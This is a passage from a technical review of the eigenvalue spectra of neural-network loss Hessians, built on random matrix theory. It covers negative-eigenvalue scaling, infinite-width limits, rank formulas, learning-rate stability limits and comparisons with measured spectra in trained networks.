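Below the critical loss ε_c, the model predicts no negative eigenvalues. With a very large amount of data, γ is close to 0, all eigenvalues of F are close to 1, and ε_c is 1/8, the loss at which the lower edge of a semicircle centred at 1 reaches zero. For γ = 1/4, ε_c is about 0.044, which corresponds to errors with a standard deviation of 0.29. At γ = 1, ε_c is zero. With more parameters than output values, F has zero eigenvalues, and arbitrarily small errors push about half of them below zero.

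### The 3/2 power law

Let ν be the fraction of eigenvalues that are negative. Near its lower edge, the density grows like the square root of the distance from the edge. If the loss is slightly above ε_c, the edge lies below zero by an amount proportional to ε − ε_c. The area under a square-root curve grows like the 3/2 power of its length, so

ν ≈ c(γ) [(ε − ε_c)/ε_c]^{3/2}.

Expanding the equation for z around the edge gives c = 2/(3π) ≈ 0.21 for very many data and c of about 0.075 for γ = 1/4. At γ = 1/4, 0.24% of the eigenvalues are negative when the loss is 10% above the critical value, and 0.67% are negative when it is 20% above.

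The exponent depends much less on the model than ε_c does, because any eigenvalue density with a square-root edge that crosses zero at a steady rate gives the same exponent.

### A better residual term for ReLU networks

The matrix S of an actual network is far from a matrix with independent entries. In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the output is linear in the first-layer weights as long as no unit switches on or off, and it is always linear in the output weights. The second derivatives are therefore non-zero only for a weight into a hidden unit paired with a weight out of the same unit. S splits into M separate blocks, one per hidden unit, each of the form

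[0, A; Aᵀ, 0], with A = (1/N) Σₙ x(n) r(n)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the inputs that activate the unit and r(n) is the vector of errors.

Each such input adds a matrix with just two non-zero eigenvalues, a and −a, where a is the length of x(n) times the length of r(n), divided by N. For large M this is γ√(ε/2). The vectors for different inputs point in random directions, so their R transforms add. About N/2 inputs are active and each block has 2M rows, which gives

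R_S(G) = (N/4M) [a/(1 − aG) − a/(1 + aG)] = γεG/(2 − γ²εG²).

Pennington and Bahri use this formula in their refined model. When γ is small, it approaches a semicircle, but with variance γε/2 instead of 2ε, because independent errors average out over many samples. At γ = 1/4, the variance is 16 times smaller than in the simple model, and the critical loss rises from 0.044 to about 0.63. The equation for G becomes quartic, but the 3/2 power law still holds.

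The two versions differ even more when there is little data. With γ = 4, three quarters of the eigenvalues of F are zero. In the simple model, half of these become negative in H when the loss is small, which is 37.5% of all eigenvalues. In the ReLU version, only a quarter of the eigenvalues of S are non-zero, so at most 12.5% of the eigenvalues of H can be negative, and half remain exactly zero.

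### How well do the assumptions hold?

Pennington and Bahri tested the free independence of F and S on a small trained ReLU autoencoder with 20 hidden units, which learned to reproduce 150 CIFAR-10 images reduced to 4 × 4 grey pixels. They compared the eigenvalues of F + S with those of F + QSQᵀ, where Q is a random rotation that preserves the eigenvalues of S but destroys any alignment with F. The two histograms differed only slightly. However, the errors, and hence S, are smaller in a trained network than at initialisation, where the test would be more demanding.

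For the power law, they searched for critical points in about 50,000 training runs of networks with 16 tanh hidden units on a memorisation task. For each γ they plotted the loss of the critical points against ν. Curves with exponent 3/2 fitted well at small ν, but the fits left both the prefactor and the critical loss free. The fitted critical loss was close to ½(1 − γ)², a formula that Pennington and Bahri could not explain and left as an open problem. For γ = 1/4 it gives 0.28, compared with 0.044 from the simple model and 0.63 from the ReLU version. (A square network of this size has just 512 parameters, so a single eigenvalue changes ν by 0.2%.)

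Searches for critical points may not actually find them. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, report that the usual methods often end in "gradient-flat" regions, where the gradient is not zero but lies approximately in a direction in which the Hessian has no curvature. The gradient's length is therefore nearly stationary there. They advise care in interpreting earlier results about critical points.

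The Gaussian errors and the spectrum of F are assumptions too. Pennington and Bahri kept the Marchenko–Pastur law for F even in the ReLU version, although the measured spectrum of F has a heavier upper tail. With unlimited data, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts every eigenvalue at 1, but in the exact one-hidden-layer theory, published a year later, the spectrum for the error-function activation runs from 0.086 to 7.51. The lower edge matters most here, because the closer it is to zero, the smaller the S needed to push it negative. For a linear network, where half of the eigenvalues of F are zero, free addition gives a critical loss of zero at every γ.

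*Free Decompression with Algebraic Spectral Curves* (2026) presents a more recent method that does not require choosing a law in advance. It fits a density to a submatrix and extrapolates it to the full matrix. One test case is the Hessian of a two-layer network at initialisation, for which the method estimates the spectrum and ν across a range of matrix sizes. It can therefore estimate ν for matrices too large to diagonalise, but it does not explain where the fitted density comes from.

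### Deep networks at infinite width

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training*, treat fully connected networks of any fixed depth without assuming free independence or Gaussian errors. They keep the number of samples fixed and let the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after the other. The weights have the NTK scaling, and the activation function must have four bounded derivatives. For the squared loss their main result is

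Tr(Hᵏ) ≈ Tr(Fᵏ) + Tr(Sᵏ) for every k ≥ 1,

where Tr(S) and Tr(S²) have finite limits, and Tr(Sᵏ) tends to zero for k ≥ 3. These are sums over all eigenvalues, not averages.

A linear network with one hidden layer, one output and one training input x shows how this can happen. In the NTK scaling, f(x) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢBᵢⱼxⱼ/√(Md), where d is the number of inputs and the squared length of x is d. The second derivative with respect to aᵢ and Bᵢⱼ is xⱼ/√(Md). Each hidden unit therefore gives ∇²f two non-zero eigenvalues, 1/√M and −1/√M. If the error is r, the sums for S are

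Tr(S) = 0,  Tr(S²) = 2r²,  Tr(S³) = 0,  Tr(S⁴) = 2r⁴/M.

With M = 1,000 and r = 1, S has 1,000 eigenvalues at 0.032 and 1,000 at −0.032, while the only non-zero eigenvalue of F is about 2. Doubling the width doubles the number of eigenvalues of S and halves their squares, so the sum of squares stays constant while each eigenvalue shrinks towards zero as the width grows.

The same scaling holds in deeper networks. S has on the order of M eigenvalues of size 1/√M, so its largest eigenvalue tends to zero as M grows. F has a fixed number of non-zero eigenvalues of order one, and multiplying their eigenvectors by S gives vectors close to zero. The product FS therefore tends to zero, which makes F and S asymptotically orthogonal. The non-zero eigenvalues of H are then approximately those of F together with those of S.

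The orthogonality and free independence results do not contradict each other, because they concern different limits. Pennington and Bahri let the number of outputs and samples grow with the width, so F and S both have eigenvalues of order one in a positive fraction of all directions. With a fixed number of outputs and samples, F occupies only a few directions, and S is small along each of them.

The eigenvalues of S need not be symmetric around zero, although they are in Pennington and Bahri's model. They are also symmetric in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, if one takes the second derivative of the ReLU to be zero. In deeper ReLU networks, the same simplification guarantees only that their sum, Tr(S), is zero. A curved activation function adds entries on the diagonal of S, and these correlate with the outputs and therefore with the errors. For the squared loss, Jacot and colleagues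 find that the average of Tr(S) at initialisation is positive for a smoothed ReLU and can be negative for the arctangent or a smoothed ReLU with its mean removed.

The first four moments, averaged over 250 networks with two hidden layers of width 5,000, closely matched the theory. The data were 256 handwritten digits of 14 × 14 pixels. At the start of training, S affected only the first two moments. In networks of width 1,000, S was small along the 20 leading eigenvectors of F, and vice versa.

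### Negative eigenvalues at initialisation

In the linear example, H has at least 999 negative eigenvalues, because S has 1,000 and adding a rank-one matrix can remove at most one. They are all close to zero, so a wide network starts at a point where the loss curves downwards in many directions, but only very slightly in each.

With ordinary weights instead of the NTK scaling, all these eigenvalues are larger by a factor of order M. The large eigenvalues of F then grow like M, and those of S grow like √M. The most negative eigenvalue can therefore become more negative as the network widens, even though its magnitude shrinks relative to the largest eigenvalue.

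Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking*, proves an upper bound on the number of negative eigenvalues of H. If S has no effect within some subspace of parameter changes, H has no negative curvature there, so the number of negative eigenvalues is at most the number of remaining dimensions. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers, changes to the second-layer weights and biases form such a subspace, because the outputs are linear in them as long as no unit switches on or off. With two inputs, two outputs and 1,000 units per hidden layer, these weights and biases account for 1,001,000 of the 1,006,002 parameters, so at most 5,002 eigenvalues, or 0.5%, can be negative. Arjevani also proves that the fraction of eigenvalues close to zero tends to one as the hidden layers widen.

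The ReLU example from the earlier sections has 1,000 inputs, so its first two layers are the same size. With N = 100 samples, changes to the first-layer weights matter only if they act on the 100 directions that the samples span. That leaves 100,000 first-layer directions and 1,000 output weights, so at most 101,000 of the 2,001,000 eigenvalues can be negative.

H also has at least 900 negative eigenvalues. For each unit in the second hidden layer, the part of S that connects its incoming weights to its output weight has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so S has at least 1,000 negative eigenvalues. Adding F, which has rank 100, can remove at most 100 of them.

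The order parameters give the size of S in this network. For a single input, the squared entries of ∇²f add up to about 3M², with equal contributions from the three pairs of layers. For two different inputs, the first-layer terms vanish because the inputs are orthogonal, and the products of entries add up to 2 · 0.302 · 0.318 · M² ≈ 0.192M². If all labels are zero, the errors are the outputs themselves, with mean square 2 and an average product of 0.99 between inputs. Hence, on average,

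Tr(S²) ≈ M²(3 · 2/100 + 0.192 · 0.99 · 0.99) ≈ 248,000.

For comparison, Tr(F²) is about 556,000. The two sums are of the same order, but F has a single eigenvalue of 709, while the 2,000 eigenvalues of the part of S just described have a root mean square of only about 10. (The theorem of Jacot and colleagues excludes the ReLU, and this calculation ignores its kink.)

Three quarters of the 248,000 come from products of errors on different inputs. If the errors were independent, as Pennington and Bahri assume, only 60,000 would remain. Assuming independence therefore underestimates S considerably at initialisation, because a random non-centred network makes similar errors on all inputs.

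How weak S is also depends on the scale of the output. Dividing the output by √M and multiplying the learning rate by M puts the network in the mean-field regime, where the NTK changes during training even at infinite width. This rescaling multiplies S by √M relative to F. S then dominates the first two moments of the Hessian at initialisation, and Jacot and colleagues expect that the largest eigenvalue of S no longer vanishes.

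### How many eigenvalues are exactly zero?

For linear networks without biases, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, count the non-zero eigenvalues at finite width. Let d be the number of independent input directions in the data, and let q be the smallest of d, the hidden widths and the number of outputs C. If all weight matrices have the highest possible rank, which random ones almost always do, then

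rank F = q(d + C − q).

The result in *Depth, Not Data* agrees with this formula. In that paper's setting, F has two distinct non-zero eigenvalues, and their multiplicities add up to the number the formula gives.

For S, Singh and colleagues prove an upper bound that matched the measured rank at initialisation in every case they tried. For the whole Hessian they found the formula

rank H = 2q(M₁ + … + M_{L−1}) − Lq² + q(d + C).

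The formula was not proved, but it matched computed Hessians exactly for many widths, depths and sample sizes. When the inputs span the whole input space, the formula gives as many zero eigenvalues as there are weights in a network whose layers are all narrower by q units.

Take the example network with linear units and at least 1,000 samples. Since it has one output, q = 1, and the ranks are:

| Matrix | Non-zero eigenvalues |
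|---|---|
| F | 1,000 |
| S | 3,999 |
| H | 4,998 |

The other 1,996,002 eigenvalues of H are zero. Their number equals 999² + 999², the number of weights in a network with layers of 999, 999, 999 and 0 units. The ranks of F and S sum to one more than the rank of H, so F and S overlap in very few directions. This is the finite-width counterpart of the orthogonality that Jacot and colleagues proved. In general, the rank grows with the sum of the layer widths, while the number of parameters grows with the products of neighbouring widths.

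Nonlinear units turn most of the exact zeros into small numbers. Singh and colleagues computed full Hessians of tanh and ReLU networks in double precision and found that the formula for linear networks still predicted where the eigenvalues drop to almost zero. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, keeping only the number of leading eigenvectors given by the formula reproduced the Hessian with a relative error of 0.002%.

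These networks were small, and the agreement cannot hold everywhere. In the square network with one hidden layer and unlimited data, the linear formula gives F a rank of M², half the number of parameters, so the other half of its eigenvalues are zero. With the error function, that other half are at least 0.086, compared with a mean of 1.11, so they are not negligible.

Some eigenvalues of the Hessian H are zero whatever the activation function. Under the cross-entropy loss, adding the same vector to the output weights of every class leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Arjevani proves that with two outputs, this invariance gives H at least one zero eigenvalue for each unit in the last hidden layer, and one more for the output biases, at any point where H exists.

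Singh and colleagues criticise random-matrix models for missing the sharp peak at zero in measured spectra. The criticism applies to the simple version of Pennington and Bahri's model, because adding a semicircle spreads out any peak. The ReLU version of the model keeps a peak when γ exceeds 2. But its inputs, hidden layer and outputs all have the same width, and the rank formula gives no zero eigenvalues for such a network when the data span the whole input space. The large peaks arise in networks with few outputs, which the model does not describe.

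### Blocks along the diagonal

When the weights into each unit are grouped together, the Hessian entries largest in magnitude often lie in square blocks along the diagonal. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern at random initialisation in a ReLU network with eight hidden units on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with both the squared loss and the cross-entropy.

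In 2004, Ronan Collobert attributed the pattern to the cross-entropy loss. For two classes, the second derivative of this loss contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, and this factor approaches zero as training succeeds. Dong and colleagues object that the factor also multiplies the diagonal blocks and that the pattern exists before training. They argue that the number of classes C is a main cause, though perhaps not the only one. Collobert saw no such pattern with the squared loss, which Dong and colleagues attribute to his use of only two classes.

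For the squared loss, the block for hidden units i and j contains the factor Σ_c v_cᵢv_cⱼ, where v_cᵢ is the weight from unit i to output c. When i and j differ, its terms largely cancel, as described earlier for the unit blocks of F, which makes it smaller by a factor of about √C. Dong and colleagues prove a precise version for Gaussian inputs, with d and N growing in proportion and the number of hidden units fixed. For large C, the ratio of the squared norms of an off-diagonal and a diagonal block is about

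(1/C) · (1 + 4d/N)/(4 + 8d/N).

With d = N and C = 100, the norm of an off-diagonal block is about 6% of that of a diagonal block. For the output weights under cross-entropy, this ratio falls faster, as 1/C. Under squared loss, the blocks that connect the weights of different outputs are exactly zero.

The proof for the cross-entropy involves products of the form XΛXᵀ in which the diagonal matrix Λ depends on the data X. To remove this dependence, Dong and colleagues replace the data inside Λ with an independent copy, show that the error vanishes for large d and N, and apply the generalised Marchenko–Pastur law. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) restates the theorem and traces this part of the pattern to the definition of matrix multiplication.

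For the squared loss, these within-layer results give no information about S. The output of a ReLU network is linear in the weights of any single layer except at the kinks, so the blocks within a layer come entirely from F. S appears only in the blocks that connect different layers. With the cross-entropy loss, the blocks between layers show periodic stripes at initialisation, which fade during training.

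Small off-diagonal blocks do not guarantee a small effect on the spectrum. With m hidden units, C classes and many samples per input dimension, each off-diagonal block has about 1/(4C) of the squared norm of a diagonal block. Each row of blocks contains m − 1 off-diagonal blocks, so their combined squared norm is about (m − 1)/(4C) of the diagonal block's. This is under 2% for eight hidden units and 100 classes, but about 25% when there are as many hidden units as classes. In a linear classifier with equal class probabilities, the off-diagonal blocks are smaller than the diagonal ones by a factor of C − 1, yet they make a fraction 1/C of the eigenvalues exactly zero.

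### Transformers

Dong and colleagues suggest that their theory may help to explain the Hessians of modern language models, because these models distinguish tens of thousands of possible next tokens. But their theorems do not cover attention. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024) derives the Hessian of a self-attention layer, but Dong and colleagues point out that it treats the weights and data as fixed matrices. It therefore does not give the distribution of eigenvalues at a random initialisation.

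Deng, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Orthogonalization Adapt to the Neural Network Hessian Structure?*, treat the weights as random. They show the Hessian of one transformer weight matrix at initialisation, with most of its mass in the diagonal blocks. Their theorems concern a simpler matrix, GGᵀ, where G is the gradient with respect to a weight matrix. Entry (i, j) of GGᵀ is the inner product of the gradients for the incoming weights of units i and j. The optimiser Muon in effect rescales its updates with a matrix of this kind, built from an average of recent gradients. That rescaling has the same block structure as the Hessian only if GGᵀ is nearly diagonal.

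For a single layer of linear attention (attention without the softmax) with Gaussian weights and tokens, the average of GGᵀ is exactly diagonal for the query, key and value weights. In a two-layer ReLU network, the diagonal entries exceed the others by a factor proportional to the width. Deng and colleagues also measured GGᵀ in untrained versions of Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Granite-4.0, and found that the diagonal was more dominant in wider models. But GGᵀ has only one row per unit and contains only first derivatives, so it does not determine the Hessian's eigenvalues or how many of them are negative.

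## Do the predictions agree with measured spectra and with training?

The formula for λ_max implies that gradient descent should fail above a certain learning rate. Training a network can test this prediction. Karakida and colleagues derived the limit and tested it in 2019. Other researchers have measured gradients and spectra directly, but mostly in trained networks, whose weights are no longer independent random numbers.

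### The limit with momentum

Practitioners often add momentum to gradient descent, so that each step includes a fraction μ of the previous one:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇E(θₜ) + μ(θₜ − θₜ₋₁).

Near a minimum with zero training error, H = F. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the distance Δₜ from the minimum then follows

Δₜ₊₁ = (1 + μ − ηλ)Δₜ − μΔₜ₋₁.

Inserting Δₜ = zᵗ gives the quadratic equation

z² − (1 + μ − ηλ)z + μ = 0.

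At ηλ = 0 its roots are 1 and μ. As ηλ grows, they become a complex pair of size √μ and later two negative numbers. The distance grows once one of these passes −1, and setting z = −1 gives ηλ = 2(1 + μ). The same η applies in every direction, so convergence requires

η < 2(1 + μ)/λ_max.

Without momentum, the largest stable learning rate is 2/λ_max. For the ReLU example, where λ_max is 709, this is about 0.0028, and with μ = 0.9 it rises to 0.0054. Momentum also speeds up training in directions of low curvature, where the steps accumulate and the parameters move as if the learning rate were η/(1 − μ), or 10η. When each method uses its largest stable learning rate, training in those directions is therefore 19 times as fast with momentum as without. Without momentum, the limit falls from 0.0060 for one hidden layer to 0.0018 for three.

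Karakida and colleagues proved that, above the limit, gradient descent never converges to a global minimum θ* that has zero error and whose weights are a random draw from the initial distribution. It may still converge to a different minimum.

For example, the two-parameter network from the first section, with output w₂w₁ and label 2, has a minimum at (1, 2) with λ = 5, so the learning-rate limit there is 0.4. If gradient descent without momentum starts at (1, 2.1) with η = 0.45, the output at first swings more and more widely around 2, with errors of up to 0.9. The swings then die down, and the weights settle at another minimum near (1.2, 1.67). Its eigenvalue is about 4.2, which is below 2/0.45 ≈ 4.44. Each step multiplies w₂² − w₁² by 1 − η²r², where r is the error, so the oscillation brings the weights closer to equal, and the minimum with equal weights has the lowest curvature.

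### The 2019 experiments

Karakida and colleagues trained tanh, ReLU and linear networks with four layers of weights, equal widths and ten outputs, using the squared loss and μ = 0.9. The training set had 100 Gaussian inputs, labelled by a random teacher network. The teacher's weights and the student's initial weights had the same variances as in their eigenvalue simulations. They varied the width and the learning rate, trained for 100 steps, and averaged the final loss over five trials. They counted a loss above 1,000 as divergence.

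For a width of 1,000, the formulas give a learning-rate limit of about 0.0029 for the ReLU networks and 0.0059 for the linear ones. Training diverged above the limit, as the theorem requires. Some networks also diverged at learning rates below it, but the range where this happened shrank as the width grew.

One hundred steps are enough for this test because the error grows quickly even when η is only slightly above the limit. If η exceeds the limit by 5% and μ is 0.9, the root larger in magnitude is about −1.5. In a quadratic loss, the error then grows by about half at every step, or by a factor of about 10¹⁷ over 100 steps. Without momentum, the error grows by only about 10% per step for the same excess.

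Karakida and colleagues repeated the experiment with handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They scaled each image to mean zero and variance one, then trained for one epoch, or one pass through the data, in batches of 500. With 50,000 images, that is again 100 updates. The results still agreed well with the predicted limits, although the inputs were not Gaussian and there was no random teacher to guarantee a suitable minimum.

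This agreement is a weaker test of the assumption about the inputs than it seems. The scaling sets the strength of each input signal to 1, as the theory requires, but does not remove the overlap between images. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of inputs would nearly double λ_max and so nearly halve the limit. This error would not change how the limit depends on the width.

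### Why the limit applies from the first step

The derivation assumes the weights are at a minimum, but training starts from random weights. This hardly matters in the teacher experiment, because the student's initial weights and the teacher's weights come from the same distribution and have the same λ_max to leading order.

For real images, a better explanation is that the argument doesn't need a minimum at all. A sufficiently wide network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters, so the vector r of prediction errors follows

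rₜ₊₁ = [(1 + μ)I − ηF*]rₜ − μrₜ₋₁.

This is the same recurrence, with the dual matrix F* in place of a single eigenvalue, and it holds from the first step. Karakida and colleagues suggest something similar by citing the conjecture that wide networks' parameters change little during training.

The results of Jacot and colleagues imply that the steepest curvature in a wide network comes from F, so the residual term, which makes H differ from F at initialisation, should not make the prediction inaccurate.

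### The limit moves during training

λ_max has little time to change in 100 steps, but it can change a great deal over longer training. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, cite 2018 measurements by Stanislaw Jastrzębski and colleagues in which the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose and then fell.

When gradient descent uses the whole training set and a fixed learning rate η, the largest eigenvalue often climbs to about 2/η. It then stays near this value while the loss continues to fall unevenly, a regime called the edge of stability. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent would diverge if an eigenvalue exceeded 2/η. In a neural network, growing oscillations can push the parameters towards lower curvature, as they do in the two-parameter example. Hayase and Karakida also found that eigenvalues had shrunk in networks trained with learning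 rates above the limit they predicted.

At the edge of stability, the largest eigenvalue depends on the learning rate instead of on κ₁ and κ₂. If the ReLU example reached this regime while training with η = 0.001, its largest eigenvalue would rise from 709 to about 2,000. The value at initialisation predicts which learning rates fail immediately, but not how sharply the loss will curve later. In the infinite-width limit with a fixed number of samples, neither movement occurs, because the NTK stays constant. The learning-rate limit also decreases with width only for ordinary weights, not with the NTK scaling.

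### Gradients in real classifiers

The theory of Karakida and colleagues also makes a prediction that does not involve training. The gradients of any one output on different inputs should point partly in the same direction, with a cosine of κ₂/κ₁ between them, while the gradients of different outputs should be nearly orthogonal. Fort and Ganguli measured these cosines for the logits (the outputs before the softmax) of fully connected and convolutional classifiers with ReLU and tanh units, on several datasets, at initialisation and after training.

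As predicted, gradients of the same logit clustered strongly, and gradients of different logits were almost orthogonal. Fort and Ganguli set the average cosine in their own model to 0.67 to match the measurements, compared with only 0.23 in the ReLU example. With many samples and the squared loss, this cosine is also the share of the trace in the outliers, so the common direction seems considerably stronger in real classifiers than in the example. Overlapping inputs would strengthen this direction.

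The measurements also show a structure that the theory lacks. Gradients of a logit clustered slightly more tightly for images of the class that the logit represents. Even a small difference in clustering can change the spectrum. Suppose that 1,000 images fall into ten equal classes, and that one output's gradients have a cosine of 0.70 for images of the same class and 0.65 for images of different classes. If the trace is 3,000, as in the example, the dual matrix for this output has one eigenvalue of about 1,970, nine of about 16, and 990 of 0.9. The nine intermediate eigenvalues would not exist if every pair of images had the same cosine.

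The Hessian spectra in Fort and Ganguli's paper come from a random model, not from networks. The model omits the residual term. Each logit gradient is a random mean vector plus independent noise, and the logits are drawn from a Gaussian distribution. With 1,000 parameters, 300 samples and ten classes, the spectrum has a bulk and nine outliers. Fort and Ganguli say that mean vectors of unequal length would produce ten outliers. This seems impossible for the part of the model that contains the mean vectors, because the softmax limits that part's rank to C − 1, or nine, just as it limits the number of outliers of F_cross.

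Fort and Ganguli's model also reproduces an observation from *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, a 2018 paper by Guy Gur-Ari, Daniel Roberts and Ethan Dyer. They found that the loss gradient lies mainly in the space spanned by the Hessian eigenvectors with the few largest eigenvalues. In the model, 71% of the gradient's squared length lies along the top ten eigenvectors.

The order parameters predict an even stronger effect at initialisation. If all labels in the ReLU example are zero, the errors equal the outputs, and about half of their squared length lies along the pattern (1, 1, …, 1). The eigenvalue for this pattern is 31 times as large as each of the others, so about 97% of the gradient's squared length lies along a single eigenvector.

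Fort and Ganguli imitated training in their model by increasing the size of the logits and their gradients. They had measured both increases in a small convolutional network during training on CIFAR-10. In the model, the largest eigenvalue first rises because the gradients grow. It then falls because the softmax probabilities approach 0 or 1, which also shrank F_cross in the classifiers of Karakida and colleagues. This offers a simple explanation for the rise and fall that Jastrzębski and colleagues had observed, although it concerns softmax classifiers, not networks trained with the squared loss.

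### Trained networks do not follow the standard laws

*Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (Granziol, 2020) compared Hessian spectra with the semicircle and Marchenko–Pastur laws. It used VGG-16, a convolutional network with about 15.3 million parameters, and PreResNet-110, a residual network with 110 layers. Both networks classified CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 classes, and most measurements come from the end of training, after 300 epochs.

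A Hessian of this size doesn't fit in any computer's memory. The Lanczos method avoids storing it by multiplying it repeatedly with a random vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients. The results give a coarse approximation of the eigenvalue density and good estimates of the largest eigenvalues.

The spectra of the full Hessians had a sharp peak at zero, an asymmetric bulk and separate outliers, and did not resemble a semicircle. Granziol then examined the two parts of VGG-16's Hessian at several stages of training.

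The Marchenko–Pastur law is the natural comparison for the Fisher part. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, which give five million output values, so there are about three parameters per output value. At that ratio, the law predicts that two thirds of the eigenvalues are zero and that a gap separates them from the rest, the largest of which is only about 13 times the smallest. The measured spectrum had no gap. Most of its eigenvalues were close to zero, and their density fell rapidly away from zero.

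The residual part did not follow the semicircle law either. Like the Fisher part, it had a sharp peak near zero, a quickly decaying density and some outliers, though its outliers were smaller. Finite size is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because Granziol cites proofs that the distance from the limiting laws shrinks at least as fast as P^(−1/4), which is about 0.016 for VGG-16. But these proofs assume independent entries, and the mismatch presumably arises because that assumption fails.

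Pennington and Bahri used these two laws in the simple version of their model. Granziol doubts that their conclusions, especially numerical predictions such as the critical loss, apply to real networks. Granziol makes a similar objection to a 2015 model by Anna Choromanska and colleagues, which treats the loss as the energy of a spin glass (a disordered magnet) and concludes that the local minima lie in a narrow band of loss values. The proof depends on the extreme eigenvalues of Gaussian random matrices and fails if the Hessian has outliers.

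Granziol also warns against assuming that H = F once a classifier makes no mistakes on its training data. The cross-entropy loss need not be zero at that point, and even a vanishing loss does not guarantee that H = F. With two classes and a probability p for the correct one, the Fisher part contains the factor p(1 − p) and the residual part contains the factor 1 − p. Both factors go to zero at the same rate as p approaches 1, so the residual part need not become negligible relative to the Fisher part.

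Two other kinds of random matrix fitted the measured spectra better. The first is a product of several independent random matrices, whose eigenvalues cluster near zero. Granziol fitted a formula for such products to the residual part and found excellent agreement. But the formula describes the eigenvalues of non-symmetric matrices, which spread over the complex plane. As a density on the real line, it would have infinite area, so the fit describes the curve's shape but doesn't explain it.

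The second kind is a sparse matrix, in which most entries are zero. In sampled rows of VGG-16's Hessian, about 84% of entries were smaller than 10⁻⁶, but only 8% were below 10⁻⁸, which is roughly the precision of the calculation. Granziol concludes that sparsity contributes to the shape but cannot explain it alone.

### Spacings follow random matrix theory

Random matrix theory predicts the distances between neighbouring eigenvalues much better. Baskerville and colleagues compared these distances in Hessians with those in the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, which consists of symmetric matrices with independent Gaussian entries. In this ensemble, the distances closely follow the Wigner surmise, and fewer than 1% are shorter than a tenth of the average. If the eigenvalues were independent, almost 10% would be.

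Such a comparison needs exact eigenvalues, so the networks had to be small. For MNIST, Baskerville and colleagues used softmax regression, a classifier without hidden layers, with 7,850 parameters, and networks with two and three hidden layers. The layer widths of these two networks imply 9,960 and 20,060 parameters, though the paper gives 9,860 for the smaller one. Other tests used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a new last layer for a pre-trained 34-layer residual network, and a regression network that predicts bicycle rentals from 13 inputs.

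To rescale the distances, Baskerville and colleagues estimated the density from two thirds of the Hessians, each computed on a batch of 64 samples, and applied it to the rest. They also used a statistic that needs no rescaling, the ratio r of two consecutive distances. For the Gaussian ensemble, its density is approximately

p(r) = 27(r + r²) / [8(1 + r + r²)^(5/2)].

Both statistics agreed closely with the Gaussian ensemble, although the spectra were not semicircular and had outliers and a large peak at zero. For MNIST, the statistics did not visibly differ between untrained and trained networks, between training and test images, or between small batches and whole datasets. The Fisher part of the regression network's Hessian gave the same result.

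The small batches are weaker evidence than the whole datasets. In softmax regression with ten classes, each image contributes at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. A batch of 64 therefore gives at most 576, so at least 7,274 of the 7,850 eigenvalues are exactly zero. A computer often returns tiny rounding errors instead of these zeros. Baskerville and colleagues discarded only eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻²⁰, which is below the size of typical rounding errors. The rounding errors that remained presumably behave like the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix, so their spacing would follow the Wigner surmise regardless of the network.

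The same problem affects the largest network. A batch of 64 can determine only 640 of the 7,850 directions in the first layer, so at least 36% of all eigenvalues must be zero, but in some batches only 29% fell below the threshold. For whole datasets, far fewer eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the ratios measured there are more convincing.

Even so, the spacings do not help to choose between theories of the density. Baskerville and colleagues varied how loss values at different points were correlated in artificial random loss functions. The resulting densities were very different, some far from a semicircle, but the distribution of ratios stayed the same.

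### How outliers depend on the batch size

Outliers can be used to test the predictions in networks too large for their eigenvalues to be computed exactly. As the ReLU example showed, the largest eigenvalue is higher on a small batch than on unlimited data. Karakida and colleagues predict an excess of α(κ₁ − κ₂)M/b for a batch of b samples.

*Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* derives a more general formula without assuming random weights. It treats the batch Hessian as a fixed matrix plus random noise whose eigenvectors point in no preferred direction. If θ is an outlier for unlimited data, the formula for a batch is

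λ ≈ θ + m/bᵘ + (k/b²ᵘ)(1/θ + c/θ²).

The constants m, k, c and u are the same for all outliers. If m = 0 and u = ½, the excess falls as 1/b, as in the theory for random weights.

The researchers measured the five largest eigenvalues for a range of batch sizes, with ten random batches of each size, at many stages of training. The quality of the fit depended strongly on the stage:

| Network | Data | At initialisation | During training | At the end |
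|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-100 | excellent | soon worse | good |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | excellent | reasonable until about epoch 225 | fails |
| Small fully connected network | MNIST | excellent | poor after one epoch | poor |

At initialisation, the fitted m was close to zero in all three networks, which agrees with the theory for random weights. But the best exponent u was generally not ½, and in the wide residual network it changed during training. Each fit also has nine adjustable numbers (the five values of θ and the four shared constants), so a good fit supports the form of the equation but does not test a numerical prediction made in advance.

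### Real images instead of Gaussian inputs

Most of the exact results assume inputs with independent components. This assumption can matter a lot. In linear regression, for example, the Fisher matrix is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs, so the inputs alone determine its spectrum.

Real images can produce a wide spread of eigenvalues even in a linear model. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, see no reason why linear models should have many eigenvalues near zero. They mention stationary signals, for which the eigenvalues are given by the power at each frequency, but in photographs this power is very uneven. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, use measurements of natural scenes in which it falls roughly as frequency to the −1.8, a factor of about 150 between the lowest and highest frequencies of a 32 × 32 image.

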